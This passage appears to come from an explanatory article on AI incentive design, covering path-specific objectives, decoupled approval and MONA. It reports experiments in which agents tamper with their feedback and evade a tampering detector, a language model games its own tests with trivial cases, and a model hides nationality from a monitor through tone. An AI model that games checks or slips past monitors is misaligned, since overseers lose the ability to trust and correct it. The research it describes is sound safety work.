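The designers may also have left a path out of the diagram. For instance, a diagram of the redesigned recommender would be wrong if the system could edit the file that stores the predictions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires designers to know the causal relationships, although many of these follow from how they built the system. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

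Finally, the theorem is about decisions that are optimal for the stated objective, and a trained system may have learned to do something else. AI developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites evidence that systems which learn to exploit flawed rewards in real coding environments can then misbehave more broadly. Carefully designing the objective for one task would therefore not necessarily remove habits the system learned on another.

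### Ignoring effects that pass through a person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the redesign to sequences of decisions. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify how that part ought to be and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. A system's own performance measure could be another, if a second system relies on it.

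A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The designers calculate it by replacing the delicate part's actual value with the value it would have had under some default behaviour. The simplest version keeps the delicate part at its starting value, as the recommender with a fixed model of the user does.

In one example, a simulated agent can reach an ice cream by a short path, which earns 10, or a long path, which earns 1 because the ice cream melts. A person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person in and take the short path. The path-specific objective is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing doesn't help and the agent takes the long path.

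If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to push anyone in or to prevent a fall.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

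The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to damage it. A puzzle box is stable because it opens when pressed in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

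The calculation is also difficult in practice. For more than one step, designers can't determine the effects it requires from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to observe things like beliefs and decide which parts of a person's life count as delicate.

### Rating an action other than the one taken

Sometimes the variable a system should have no reason to influence is its own feedback. An assistant that learns from its user's ratings might learn to alter the ratings instead of helping. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, addressed this by separating the action the system takes from the action a supervisor rates.

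At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and submits the other for a rating. Training uses only the rating.

Suppose an agent can do its task, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the system records. The agent currently presses it half the time.

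| Action rated | True rating | Recorded rating if the agent also takes this action | Average recorded rating if the agent draws its action separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Under ordinary training, pressing the button looks much better than doing the task. When the two draws are separate, the agent can still press the button, but this inflates both ratings by 5 on average, so the task stays 1 point ahead.

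The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. If the button raised only the ratings of button-pressing, pressing it would average 5 while doing the task still averaged 1, and the method would fail. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

They tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback, so an agent could corrupt it by moving a block. The table gives results for agents trained in different ways.

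| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward for apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level, and with a different learning algorithm it reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Removing a statistical correction from that algorithm raised the rate to 19 percent, although the feedback was the same. Designers therefore can't tell from the feedback alone what a system will learn to pursue.

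The tampering detector caught all tampering by an agent that trained without it. Once detection was penalized, the agent learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

The agents in both approval rows learned from ratings of each action's overall usefulness, and training maximised only the next rating. This accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. An agent that received ratings of its own actions still tampered if it came across a block on its way to the apples, but it didn't go looking for one. These results are averages of only two training runs, and the ratings came from a network that had learned from the true reward and would make fewer mistakes than human supervisors.

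### Training without a stake in later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used this short-sightedness as a safeguard in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

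reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval.

The overseer bases the approval on an estimate of how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. Using the path criterion, the researchers proved that a MONA agent has a control incentive on its current situation, reward and approval, but not on later situations or rewards. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. But it has a stake in the approval, so it may still gain by making an action look better than it is.

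In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, however little they covered, and then for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged.

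MONA earned less reward but produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests, probably because it removed the incentive to write trivial tests. Suppose the model earns 1 for writing either trivial or thorough tests, and its program then earns 1 on trivial tests but 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests by 2 to 1.7. MONA counts only the first score, so it favours neither. The model presumably wrote varied tests because it already tended to, and a model without that tendency might not have.

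In the second experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70 percent of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

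Ordinary training produced a model that scored above the limit for models that don't use nationality, yet a monitor that checked its summaries for references to nationality hardly ever flagged them. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described one teacher's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, and as "leaving very little disposable income" when she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored close to the limit.

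The third experiment used a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Heath (2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*) confirmed from the published data that an ordinarily trained agent cheated this way 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always cheating, so it doesn't work merely by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

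In the grid, when the researchers removed the approval but kept the short-sighted training, the agent had no reason to do the work and did not learn the task. It needed a longer horizon to learn it, and longer horizons made cheating more likely.

A fourth experiment, with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead the agents to collude, but it didn't, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

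### The cost of relying on approval

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the loans. An overseer who watched the whole process and rewarded the final result would recreate ordinary training.

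This restriction can keep the system from learning good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. With a perfect overseer, the restriction would in principle not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. But a system that can only modestly improve on its overseer's plans may be a poor substitute for one that finds its own. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

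MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers don't guarantee that MONA prevents longer tricks either, since an agent might find one by chance or pursue one because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere in training.

The strong results on the grid relied on approval calculated from a policy that already performed the task perfectly, and designers who had such a policy would have little need to train another. The original study found that moderately inaccurate approval could still work with a suitable horizon. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent using these models never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent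 of the time.

That zero is hard to interpret because an agent that usually fails has few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might have made the agents competent at the task or at cheating.

### Qualities that the evaluation misses

Any overseer will miss some qualities of a system's work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied economic work on incomplete measures by Holmstrom and Milgrom and by Baker to the reward models that AI developers use to score their systems' answers. They proved that, under their assumptions, an optimised system puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

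For each quality, they calculate a distortion index,

λ × (weight in the evaluation / true importance) + (1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the system's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest follows the designers' real goals. Suppose λ is 0.5. A pleasant tone that counts for twice its true importance has an index of 1.5. Accuracy that counts for half its importance has 0.75, and an unmeasured quality has 0.5. If all three are equally important and equally easy to improve, the system works hardest on its tone. Designers could calculate the index before releasing a system, because they can inspect the reward model in a way that an employer can't inspect most human judgements.

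In the notation of the small model, λ is similar to the stake b, and 1 − λ to intrinsic motivation t. But Wang and Huang assume that the system always uses its whole computation budget, so reducing λ improves how the system divides its effort without reducing the total, whereas an employee who loses a bonus may do less. The result also assumes that whatever the evaluation doesn't drive is directed at the right goals.

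Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as systems gain more tools, because evaluators need to check how the tools work together. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero. Wang and Huang acknowledge that work on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one, so they probably overstate the practical difficulty.

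They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better, so making the system more capable could leave its designers worse off. They give only a partial proof, and no experiment has tested the conjecture.
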